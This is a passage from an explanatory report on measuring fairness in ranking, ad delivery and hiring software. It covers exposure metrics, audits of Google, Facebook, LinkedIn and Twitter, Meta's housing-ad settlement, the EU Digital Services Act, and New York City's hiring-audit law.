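| Pairs from the same group | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| Pairs from different groups | 35.6% | 2.6% |

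The original model had ranked each group ahead of the other about as often as users preferred it, so a rough calibration check would have shown little wrong. Beutel and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can fail completely on pairs from different groups. For instance, a model that gave every item its group's average click rate would be calibrated, but it would always rank the less popular group last, even for users who wanted it.

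The experiment is good evidence that the penalty closed the gap it targeted, but the researchers tested only pairs of items that an earlier stage of the system had already picked as relevant. Clicks are also an imperfect label, since users may prefer one group's items out of prejudice.

### What users get, and what it costs them

Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) is the usual measure of how useful a list is to its readers. It is the sum of each item's score times its exposure. Dividing it by the DCG of the best possible order gives normalized DCG (NDCG), which is 1 for a perfectly ordered list. An auditor can check for unequal service by comparing average NDCG across groups of users. An overall average can hide poor results for a small group, as it did in face recognition.

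High average quality can also hide harm to providers. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) notes that hiring software may have a high NDCG overall while consistently ranking one demographic version of a résumé lower.

Checking users and providers separately can miss a problem. Suppose a site with equal numbers of men and women shows a well-paid job only to the men and a badly paid one only to the women. Both employers get equal exposure. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) records the expected exposure of every item to every user in one table, which makes the split between men and women obvious, and compares that exposure with a target.

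Users' and providers' interests conflict when fairness to providers requires ranking less relevant items higher. In the example from Singh and Joachims, giving both groups equal exposure lowers DCG by 0.4%, because the applicants' scores are nearly equal. If the scores in group B were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, equal exposure would lower DCG by about 21%, and employers would keep seeing people they couldn't hire. Exposure in proportion to merit would lower DCG much less, provided the scores are right.

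In Beutel and colleagues' live tests, retraining mostly left users' overall engagement unchanged. That is encouraging, but the subgroup was so small that even a large change in its ranking would barely affect the average user.

*Beyond Exposure* (2026) notes that providers ultimately care about income, and that equal exposure need not produce equal income. If each view earns one seller $1 and another $3, the second seller makes three times as much from the same number of views. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) makes a similar point about services that match people with one another, where a fair share of exposure helps keep users only when that share happens to be what they need.

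### How the metrics disagree and break down

Raj and Ekstrand put the main metrics into common notation and applied them to real systems. They measured fairness between male and female authors in four methods for recommending books, and between authors from richer and poorer economies in three sets of systems for searching scholarly papers. They then used each metric to order the systems from fairest to least fair. The orders differed substantially, and metrics that agreed on one dataset often disagreed on another. Raj and Ekstrand could not tell which features of the metrics caused the disagreement.

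Raj and Ekstrand had to leave out the metrics based on rND because of missing group labels and other failures. These metrics treat a list with fewer than ten labelled items as perfectly fair, because they first check the ranking at the tenth item. Ratio metrics fail in other ways, such as becoming infinite when the group in the denominator has no exposure. For a single ranking, they recommend comparing each group's share of total exposure with a target share. In the six-person example, B gets 36% of the exposure against a target of 50%.

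*Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2022) lists 13 properties that a good metric might have, such as showing which group is disadvantaged and staying within fixed limits, and checks 11 metrics against them. Most had only a few of the properties, especially when the list covered the whole population, as it does when an employer ranks every applicant. One problem is that an auditor can't safely compare exposure ratios from lists of different lengths. If 100 members of A came before 100 members of B, the ratio would be 0.66 instead of 0.55, although the order is just as one-sided.

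Missing group labels can change a metric's value even when the metric can still be calculated. In the example, if the first applicant's group is unknown and the auditor leaves that person out, the exposure ratio rises from 0.55 to 0.69. Leaving out the last applicant instead raises it only to 0.58. Kırnap, Ekstrand and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments*, developed a way to choose a sample of items to label and estimate four ranking metrics from it. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (2025) estimates rND and rKL when group labels are missing.

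Ties cause a different problem. If all six applicants had a score of 0.80 and the software listed them in order of registration, that order would cause the entire gap in exposure. Shuffling tied applicants on each search would remove the gap without disadvantaging employers. *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings* (2026), an unpublished draft, looks for the fair ranking closest to an unfair one that contains ties. Ties complicate the calculation but make it easier to meet a fairness condition at every cutoff.

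Recent work has found faults in the metrics for individual items too. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) examines eight families of these metrics and identifies five theoretical limitations, three of them new. *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* (2025) reports that some formulas make the calculation crash, and describes corrections. It also warns that group metrics can't replace individual ones.

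*Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) addresses both levels with the generalized entropy index, a measure of inequality that splits into a part between groups and a part within them. The paper also tests whether systems rank in the same order when the index is made more or less sensitive to particular kinds of inequality. One version of the index is half the variance of exposure divided by the square of mean exposure. For the six applicants, it is 0.080. The gap between groups A and B accounts for 53% of this inequality, and gaps within each group account for the other 47%, which would remain if the gap between A and B were closed.

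## Audits of deployed advertising, search and feed systems, 2013 to 2026

Most ranking metrics require an auditor to see the whole list and know who is on it and who looked at it. Almost nobody has all this information about a working platform. Outsiders can run searches, create accounts or buy advertisements. A company's own staff can see nearly everything, but the company decides what to test and publish. An auditor's access therefore limits what they can compare and which explanations they can rule out.

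### Searches and test accounts

Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, noticed that a Google search for her name produced an ad headlined "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?". The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sells public records and had no arrest record under that name. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), Sweeney tested whether such ads appeared more often for Black people's names.

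The ads appeared only for exact combinations of first and last name, so Sweeney needed the names of real people. Starting with first names given mainly to Black or mainly to white babies, and taking many of these names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, Sweeney collected 2,184 full names from the web. Each was searched on google.com and on reuters.com, a news site that carried Google's ads.

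| | Black-identifying names | White-identifying names |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters: names with an Instant Checkmate ad | 488 | 638 |
| Reuters: ad mentioned arrest | 291 (60%) | 308 (48%) |
| Google: names with an Instant Checkmate ad | 366 | 66 |
| Google: ad suggested an arrest | 335 (92%) | 53 (80%) |

Both gaps are statistically significant and about 11 percentage points, but which site looks worse depends on which ads the ratio compares. Sweeney applied the four-fifths rule with a neutral ad as the favourable outcome. On the counts in the table, the impact ratio is 0.78 on Reuters and 0.43 on Google, so Google looks far worse. Dividing the rates of arrest ads instead gives 1.24 on Reuters and 1.14 on Google, so Reuters looks slightly worse.

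The percentages also exclude every name for which no ad from the company appeared. Sweeney's counts for each first name add up to about 835 Black-identifying and 1,349 white-identifying full names. On Google, an ad suggesting an arrest therefore appeared for 40% of all the Black-identifying names and 4% of the white-identifying ones. Most of that disparity came from how often the company's ads appeared at all for each group, which the published test does not measure.

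Instant Checkmate said it had given Google the same ad texts for groups of last names, regardless of first name. If so, Google's software may have learned from people's clicks which text to show with which name. Searches alone can't confirm this, because they show only the ad Google selected.

Amit Datta, Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta came closer to a controlled experiment in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2015). Their software ran 1,000 simulated users, set half to male and half to female in Google's ad settings, and sent them all to the same job sites. It then recorded the ads they saw on a news site. A career coach's ads for jobs paying over $200,000 appeared 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group.

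Random assignment shows that the gender setting caused the gap, but not who was responsible. The coach may have asked Google to show the ads to men, other advertisers may have outbid the coach to reach women, or Google's software may have predicted that men would click more. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) note in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* that neither this study nor Sweeney's could separate the platform's role from the other causes.

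Image search raises a different problem, the choice of benchmark. In 2015 Matthew Kay, Cynthia Matuszek and Sean Munson compared Google's image results for 45 occupations with American employment figures. Women made up 11% of the people pictured for "CEO" but 27% of actual chief executives, and 25% of the people pictured for "author" but 56% of actual authors. Women were overrepresented in the pictures of telemarketers, at 64% compared with about half of actual telemarketers. An auditor who thinks search results should reflect the workforce would want 27% of the pictured chief executives to be women, while one who thinks results should not repeat the workforce's inequality might want 50%.

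### Buying ads to see who receives them

Anyone who buys an ad gets a report on who saw it, so outside auditors can buy ads to get data that searches cannot provide. They also choose the target audience, so they know that their targeting did not cause any gap between groups in who saw the ad.

The platform still decides which members of that audience see the ad. On Facebook, each chance to show an ad sets off an auction, which the ad with the highest total value wins:

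Total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is the platform's estimate of how likely the user is to click or take another action the advertiser wants. Suppose an advertiser bids $10 for a click on a job ad with a quality score of 0.05, and the platform predicts that 3% of men and 1% of women will click. The ad's total value is 0.35 for men and 0.15 for women. If the best competing ad is worth 0.20 for every user, the job ad reaches all of the men and none of the women, although the advertiser bid the same for both.

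Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, showed that Facebook's ad delivery skewed by gender and race. They bought job ads and gave all of them the same target audience. The ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female, and the audience for taxi company ads was 75% Black.

Both the advertiser's budget and the ad's content affected the skew. To test whether viewers' reactions to the pictures caused it, the team made some images almost transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the picture. Delivery remained skewed, which is strong evidence that Facebook's software classified the images and predicted who would be interested before users could respond.

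### Jobs with equal qualifications

A platform could argue that more men than women are qualified for lumber work, and that showing the ad to qualified people is lawful. Title VII allows an employer to show a preference based on a genuine occupational qualification. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann designed their audit to test this defence.

They reasoned that an ad can reach only people whom the advertiser has targeted, whom the platform considers qualified, and who are online while the ad runs. Without discrimination, the share of women should be the same among people who see the ad as in this eligible pool. An outsider cannot see the pool, so the audience of a single ad is weak evidence of whether discrimination occurred.

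An audit can control for the composition of the audience by running two ads at the same time, aimed at the same people, for jobs that require the same qualifications but whose existing workforces differ. One pair advertised delivery jobs at Domino's, a pizza chain where 98% of drivers were men, and at Instacart, a grocery service where more than half were women.

Suppose women are 40% of those who see the Domino's ad and 50% of those who see the Instacart ad. Both ads draw on the same unseen pool, so its make-up can't explain the 10-point gap. Qualifications can't explain it either, since anyone who can deliver groceries by car can deliver pizza. The platform probably predicted interest from the sex of the people who already do each job.

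LinkedIn reported its ads' audiences by county but not by sex. The team therefore uploaded a list of North Carolina voters that contained only men from half of the state's counties and only women from the other half, so that they could infer a viewer's sex from the county. They repeated tests with the sexes swapped to make sure that differences between the counties weren't causing a gap.

The audit ran in February 2021 and tested pairs of job ads for delivery drivers, software engineers and sales associates, repeating each pair on three audiences. It found statistically significant skew on Facebook that qualifications could not justify, but none on LinkedIn. The Domino's ad reached a larger share of men than the Instacart ad, matching the gender difference between the two companies' workforces.

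The Facebook result is convincing because the design rules out the main innocent explanations. More women than men may want to work for Instacart, but the law's exception covers only differences in qualifications, not in interest.

The LinkedIn result is weaker evidence that its delivery is fair, for two reasons. First, some of the samples were small. Many ads had several thousand impressions, but at the study's minimum of 340 per ad, a gap of less than about 7.5 percentage points would not be significant. Second, the method measures only the difference between two ads. If LinkedIn had shown both driver ads to an audience that was 70% male, the gap would have been zero and the platform would have passed, even if women made up half of the pool. The audit also could not test equal opportunity, which would require knowing how often qualified women and men saw each ad.

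### Tests by LinkedIn and Twitter

LinkedIn tested its own recruiter search by comparing each gender's share of the top results with its share of all the candidates who matched the search. Geyik and colleagues reported in 2019 that only 33% of searches had representative results before the company began re-ranking them, and 95% did afterwards. The average skew of the worse-off gender in the top 100 rose from −0.259 to −0.011. Because skew is a logarithm, that gender went from holding roughly 77% of its intended places to 99%. An experiment on live users found no significant change in how many messages recruiters sent or how many candidates accepted.

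LinkedIn compared its results with the pool of candidates who met the recruiter's criteria. If a recruiter asks for ten years of unbroken experience, that pool excludes women who took time off to raise children, and results that match it still count as fair. LinkedIn measured only who appeared in the results, not whom recruiters hired.

Twitter published two internal audits. The first examined the software that cropped photos in its feed, after users complained that it preferred white faces. In 2021 Kyra Yee, Uthaipon Tantipongpipat and Shubhanshu Mishra joined photos of two celebrities from different groups and recorded which face the software chose. Demographic parity would have meant choosing each group half the time. The company reported that the software departed from parity by 8% in favour of women over men and by 4% in favour of white people over Black people. The racial gap was 7%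 among women and 2% among men, so an audit by race alone would have understated it for Black women.

These gaps were modest, but Twitter largely stopped automatic cropping. The researchers argued that equal rates would not solve the problem, because people should be able to decide how a photo presents them. A parity metric can't detect that harm, since software that cropped everyone badly at the same rate would pass.

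The second audit, *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (2022) by Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, measured how Twitter's ranked timeline affected the reach of politicians' posts in 2020. When Twitter introduced this timeline in 2016, it kept a randomly chosen 1% of users on the old chronological one, and the audit used them as a control group. An amplification of 0% means that the ranked timeline gave posts the same reach as the chronological one, relative to the size of each group, and 100% means that it doubled their reach.

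| Country | Main left-leaning party | Main right-leaning party |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Liberals, 43% | Conservatives, 167% |
| United Kingdom | Labour, 112% | Conservatives, 176% |

The mainstream right gained more than the mainstream left in all seven countries studied except Germany. The experiment randomly assigned millions of accounts, which no outsider could have done. It shows that the ranked timeline caused the difference in reach, but not why. Right-leaning politicians may have written posts that drew more replies, and a ranking based on engagement would promote such posts whatever their politics. The two groups of users also weren't fully separate, since a post that ranking made popular could reach people on the old timeline when someone they followed shared it.

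### The metric in Meta's settlement

A legal settlement set both the metric and the pass mark for Facebook's housing ads. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged the company in 2019 with housing discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) ended the resulting lawsuit. Meta, Facebook's owner, denied wrongdoing but paid a civil penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build what it called the Variance Reduction System.

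The system compares two audiences for each housing ad. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw any ad on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days. The actual audience is the part of that group that saw the housing ad. Both audiences are measured in impressions, meaning single showings of an ad, so people who see more ads count for more. If 100 eligible men each saw 1,000 ads in the month and 100 eligible women each saw 500, the eligible audience is counted as two-thirds male.

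The variance of an ad is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the baseline and its share of the ad's impressions:

Variance = ½ × Σ |baseline share − delivered share|

If the baseline is half men and half women and the ad's impressions are 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is 10%, the share of impressions that would have to move from women to men to match the baseline. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and addresses with a version of BISG. When an ad's audience differs from the baseline, the system raises or lowers the bid to reach more people from the underrepresented groups.

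Adding up the groups in this way can hide a large gap for a small group. Consider this example:

| Group | Baseline share | Delivered share | Delivered / baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 66% | 1.10 |
| Black | 15% | 8% | 0.53 |
| Hispanic | 15% | 16% | 1.07 |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 1.00 |

The variance is 7%, which meets the looser of the settlement's two thresholds. But Black users get about half their baseline share, and the impact ratio between them and white users is 0.48. A group that makes up 5% of the baseline could receive no impressions, and the variance could still be 5%, which meets the stricter threshold too.

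The settlement sets targets for coverage, the share of housing ads whose variance is below a threshold, so Meta does not have to keep every ad below it. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives the results for May to August 2024.

| Variance allowed | Target, ads with 300 or more impressions | Reported | Target, ads with more than 1,000 | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
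| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met all eight targets, although about one in six of the ads with at least 300 impressions still had a variance by race above 10%. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays with the government's consent, recalculated the coverage and got the same figures. This match offers limited reassurance, because the firm started from totals that Meta had supplied for each ad. It had no records of individual users, so it invented a dataset to study how the method behaved. On those data, the results changed with the probability threshold for assigning a user to a race, which Meta sets at 50%. A user near that threshold may be put in the wrong group, as with the estimates of race in lending.

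The agreement let the reviewer request any information needed to verify the targets, but the reviewer's task did not include assessing whether the targets measured the right thing.

The settlement's four-year term ran until 27 June 2026, and it does not require Meta to keep the system afterwards. The Justice Department's page on the case lists five Guidehouse reports, the last updated in December 2024. The department's separate page of compliance updates, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination*, was still dated January 2025 a year later. The published results therefore stop at August 2024, 22 months before the term ended.

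### An outside test of Meta's system

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined what the targets allow and then tested the system by buying ads. One objection is that variance is calculated from impressions rather than the number of people reached. A housing ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman has equal impressions for both sexes, so its variance is zero against an even baseline, even though it reached 100 times as many men as women.

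Coverage has a similar gap because it counts an ad with 1,000 impressions the same as one with a million. In a sample of 32,867 political ads from 2024, the largest 19% received 79% of all impressions. If housing ads have a similar distribution, Meta could meet an 81% target by correcting only the smaller ads, leaving most impressions uncorrected. Nobody has shown that Meta did this, but the reviewer's published coverage figures could not reveal it.

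To test the system itself, the team ran 36 pairs of identical ads, each for 24 hours with a budget of $20. They declared one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which turns the system on, and left the other undeclared. The ads were for hair products, golf, colleges, insurance and financial services rather than housing, because Meta may reject an undeclared housing ad.

The system reduced variance. In all 18 pairs that measured race, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. For sex, 15 of 18 ads were already below 5% without the system, so there was little to correct. Outsiders can't see Meta's baseline, so the team estimated it as the average delivery of the ads with the system on, which makes those ads look close to the baseline almost by definition. But ads for golf and for a hair product aimed at Black women would normally reach very different people, and the system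 brought both near the same mix, which is good evidence of a real effect.

With the system on, ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of six comparisons with the hair ad, both groups saw it less often. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means making groups equal by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. The settlement permits it because variance measures only each group's share of the audience.

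Meta had said in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would extend the system to job and credit ads, which the settlement does not cover. Without the system, 60–65% of the hair ad's impressions in the outside test went to Black users. The share fell to 43–44% when the team declared the ad as housing, but only to 55–60% when they declared it as a job or credit ad. The test used one ad and three audiences, so the result may not hold for every job ad, and Meta publishes no targets or results for those categories that would allow a check.

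Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler method, splitting the $20 into four campaigns of $5, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In most tests this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did with the same money. A landlord could not copy the method, because the settlement bars targeting housing ads by race or sex, but Meta could apply it on advertisers' behalf. The loss of reach therefore resulted from how Meta built its system rather than from equal delivery itself.

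*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a guide for lawyers by the American civil rights group Upturn, adds that the system ignores disability, national origin, and combinations such as race and sex. The guide recommends measuring reach instead of impressions and giving outside auditors enough data to check the results.

### European rulings on job ads

European regulators have relied on simpler evidence. Global Witness, a campaign group, bought job ads on Facebook in several countries without targeting them by sex. In its first test, in Britain in 2021, 96% of the people who saw an ad for mechanics were men and 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses were women.

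Complaints based on such tests led to findings by two national equality bodies in 2025. In February the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated by sex in how Facebook showed job ads to Dutch users. In October France's Défenseur des droits found that Facebook's delivery of job ads amounted to indirect discrimination. Neither body can impose a fine or issue a binding order, so the findings matter mainly as evidence for later court cases.

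Unlike the Domino's and Instacart pair, the tests did not control for qualifications. They may not need to under the European rules on indirect discrimination, because the company must justify such a gap and holds the data it could use to do so. The lack of a numerical threshold hardly mattered with gaps of more than 90 percentage points, but it would matter more for a job ad whose audience was 55% male.

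### Men's and women's reach on LinkedIn

In 2025 some LinkedIn users tried to audit its feed themselves. According to The Independent, the entrepreneurs Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans asked two men to publish the same post at the same time as they did. The women had more than 154,000 followers between them and the men about 9,400, yet the men's posts had much higher reach and engagement.

Other women then changed the gender on their profiles. The communications strategist Megan Cornish reported a 399% rise in views, but she had also reworded posts to sound more masculine. A reporter for the news agency AFP saw thousands more impressions in the week after switching to male, and another user reported a rise of 244%, according to Mathrubhumi. But TechFinitive quotes Cass Cooper, a Black woman whose visibility fell after the same change.

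The women's experiences are a good reason to investigate, but the tests can't isolate the effect of gender. Reach varies widely from post to post, and comparing one week with the next also picks up changes in topic, timing and wording. People whose views quadrupled were more likely to write about it than people who saw no change. Four accounts are too few to separate the effect of the posters' sex from other differences between them, such as how active their followers were.

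LinkedIn replied that its ranking uses hundreds of signals but no demographic information (Business Report, 2025). Its head of responsible AI, Sakshi Jain, said that differences between posts shown side by side do not by themselves imply bias (Social Media Today, *Does LinkedIn's algorithm promote male profiles over female?*). Jain is right about the comparisons, but other data can stand in for gender. If the ranking favours a writing style that more men use, women will lose reach even though the software never uses the gender field. The rise that Cornish saw after rewording posts fits that explanation at least as well as it fits direct use of gender.

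A better test would recruit several hundred users and have each toss a coin every week to decide which gender to display, without changing anything else. That would measure the effect of the profile setting. To find out whether women get less reach for posts of similar quality, a researcher would need LinkedIn's own records and a measure of quality other than clicks, which the ranking influences.

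### Data access under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act creates a legal way to obtain such records. It places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, LinkedIn and X (formerly Twitter). These platforms must assess the risks their systems pose to fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, pay for an independent audit every year, and keep a public archive of the ads they show.

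The audits check whether a platform has met its duties under the act, which sets no fairness metric or threshold. A platform can pass without anyone computing selection rates or exposure by sex. The ad archives must include the total number of people an ad reached and the main targeting criteria, but they need not break the audience down by race or sex. Anyone who wants to know whether delivery was skewed still has to buy ads or obtain internal data.

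Article 40 of the act lets researchers apply to a national regulator for a platform's internal data. The regulator checks that they are independent of commercial interests, that they can protect the data and that the project concerns a systemic risk in the EU. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to hand over the data. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, more than two years after the act began to apply to the largest platforms. A separate provision gives researchers access to data that are already public, such as posts and view counts.

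In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. That December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to data and running a deficient ad archive.

With internal records, researchers could measure things they cannot measure by buying ads, such as how often women and men with similar work histories saw the same job. They would still need experiments, because records of past delivery mix the ranking's effect with that of users' own behaviour. European platforms seldom record ethnicity, and data protection law restricts inferring it, so a researcher with full access to a feed may be able to compare men and women but not Black and white users.

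## Hiring audits and the laws behind them, 2021 to 2026

In 2021, the New York City Council passed Local Law 144, which makes employers publish audits of their hiring software. Enforcement began in July 2023. An employer or employment agency may use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year and the employer or agency has posted a summary of the results on its website and notified the candidates.

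The law covers software whose score, classification or recommendation substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement. Under the city's rules, software does this when the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to override a human conclusion. A company whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

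### What the auditor must calculate

For tools that select people, New York City requires a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. In the city's worked example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, which gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.84.

For tools that only give scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample. Each category's "scoring rate" is the share of its members who score above that median, and the impact ratio compares scoring rates instead of selection rates. In the city's second example, which uses a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", 18 of 28 Hispanic applicants and 15 of 40 white applicants score above the median, so the white scoring rate is 0.58 times the Hispanic rate.

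An auditor who uses the median score doesn't need to know which scores an employer accepts, but few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people from each of two groups, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 200 people with the highest scores, and 180 of them belong to the first group, the selection rates are 18% and 2%, and the actual impact ratio is 0.11.

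An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the omission and still publish the category's size and rate. In the city's first example, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women, and the auditor could omit it. That is reasonable because the tool selected 7 of only 17 women, and one more selection would raise the ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. But the precision of a rate depends on the number of people in the group, not on their share of the total. In a sample of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a reliable ratio.

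An audit should normally use historical data, meaning data from real use of the tool. The auditor may pool data across jobs and employers, as in the city's first example. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some of its own data or has never used the tool. When the historical data are insufficient for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use "test data", which the rules define only as data that are not historical.

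The law sets no passing score. The *AEDT FAQ* from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, says employers need not take any specific action because of the results. An employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies by posting it, but posting it also gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue under other laws. Employers therefore have a reason to conclude that their software falls outside the law's definition.

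### What employers published

The city has no public register of audits. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for them on the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had posted an audit. In an earlier search, published in 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues had found only 13 distinct reports. They called the situation "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking the law or has decided that the law doesn't cover its software.

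In Wright's sample, 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8, while 53% of the audits in the larger sample contained at least one ratio below 0.8. These figures are compatible because each audit reports many ratios. The city's first example has 23, and if each had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of such audits would contain at least one low ratio. None of the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from a comparison by sex alone.

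Many of the audits contain little information about the employer that posted them. Of the 44 reports, 75% used historical data, 16% used test data, and the rest were unclear. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which will produce near-equal rates whatever the real tool does. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits that seem to share the same underlying results, all for tools from HireVue, a vendor of video interviews and other assessments. Readers of an audit that pools data from several employers usually can't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted it. 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate as the rules require.

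The largest gap is in the demographic data. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Suppose a tool selected s of the n known members of a group, and x more applicants have no recorded group. If all x belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between

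s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

The city's first example has 250 applicants whose demographic category is unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool had rejected them, the Black selection rate would be 170/640 and the impact ratio would be 0.51 instead of 0.84. If the tool had selected them, the ratio would be 1.27. Across the audits that gave the necessary numbers, 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8 in this way.

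That calculation assumes the worst case for each group separately, and those worst cases can't all be true at once. If the unknown applicants instead have the same mix of groups as the known ones, 28% of the ratios could still fall below 0.8. The published ratios may be correct, but many of them can't support a claim that the tool passed.

Enforcement was weak for the first two years. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the city had found one. The department has since gained money, staff and a more combative commissioner, Sam Levine, and WilmerHale advises companies in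 *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect tougher enforcement in general. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

### The pymetrics games

The best evidence about what pooling hides comes from one vendor, pymetrics, which another company bought in 2022. Its clients had job applicants play 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, trust and planning ability. For each client's role, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in that role from random people in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5. Employers seldom considered applicants it did not recommend.

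The company pymetrics tried to prevent adverse impact and invited outsiders to check. In a 2021 study that the company funded, Christo Wilson and colleagues inspected seven of its models and found that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. In 2023 the company's researchers published selection rates for all applications pooled, and no group's impact ratio was low enough to prompt scrutiny under American guidelines.

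Neither result shows whether applicants for a given job faced adverse impact, though both may well be correct. The first concerns how seven models were built, not how they treated later applicants. The second uses the wrong unit of analysis, as Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. The federal guidelines were written to examine one employer's selection for a job, but pymetrics had pooled the jobs of all its clients. If a vendor recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, its pooled rates for men and women could still be equal.

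Less extreme differences cancel out too. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants apply for each of two jobs.

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 80% | 60% | 0.75 |
| Job 2 | 20% | 40% | 0.50 |
| Both jobs pooled | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

Under the four-fifths rule, the selection rate is too low for white applicants in job 1 and for Black applicants in job 2. Both gaps are about three standard deviations, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The audit shows no disparity when it pools the two jobs.

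### Results by position

Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics's records from December 2018 to December 2022, under an agreement that gave the company no veto over what they published. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The researchers counted a position as having adverse impact only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They tested only positions with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race.

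| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled rate divided by the white rate | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact, before correction | 8.5% | 17.6% | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| Positions with adverse impact, after correction | 5.3% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Group's applications that went to the positions left after correction | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
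| Applicants who applied to at least one of those positions | 18.5% | 30.7% | 2.0% | 1.1% |

The pooled figures are consistent with the company's analysis, since every ratio is well above 0.8. When tested individually, 136 of 772 positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%, left 82 positions, about four of which might be false alarms.

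The last two rows count everyone who applied to a flagged position, including people the model recommended. A better measure of the harm is the shortfall, the number of extra recommendations a group would have received if each flagged position had recommended it as often as the position's most selected group. The shortfall was 11,513 recommendations for Black applicants and 29,320 for Asian applicants. Adding the missing recommendations would raise the pooled Black rate from 52.5% to about 60%, above the white rate. So the pooled gap was small mainly because large gaps in a minority of positions were averaged with the other positions. Opposite gaps cancelled each other out in the two-job example, but that had little effect here because only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants.

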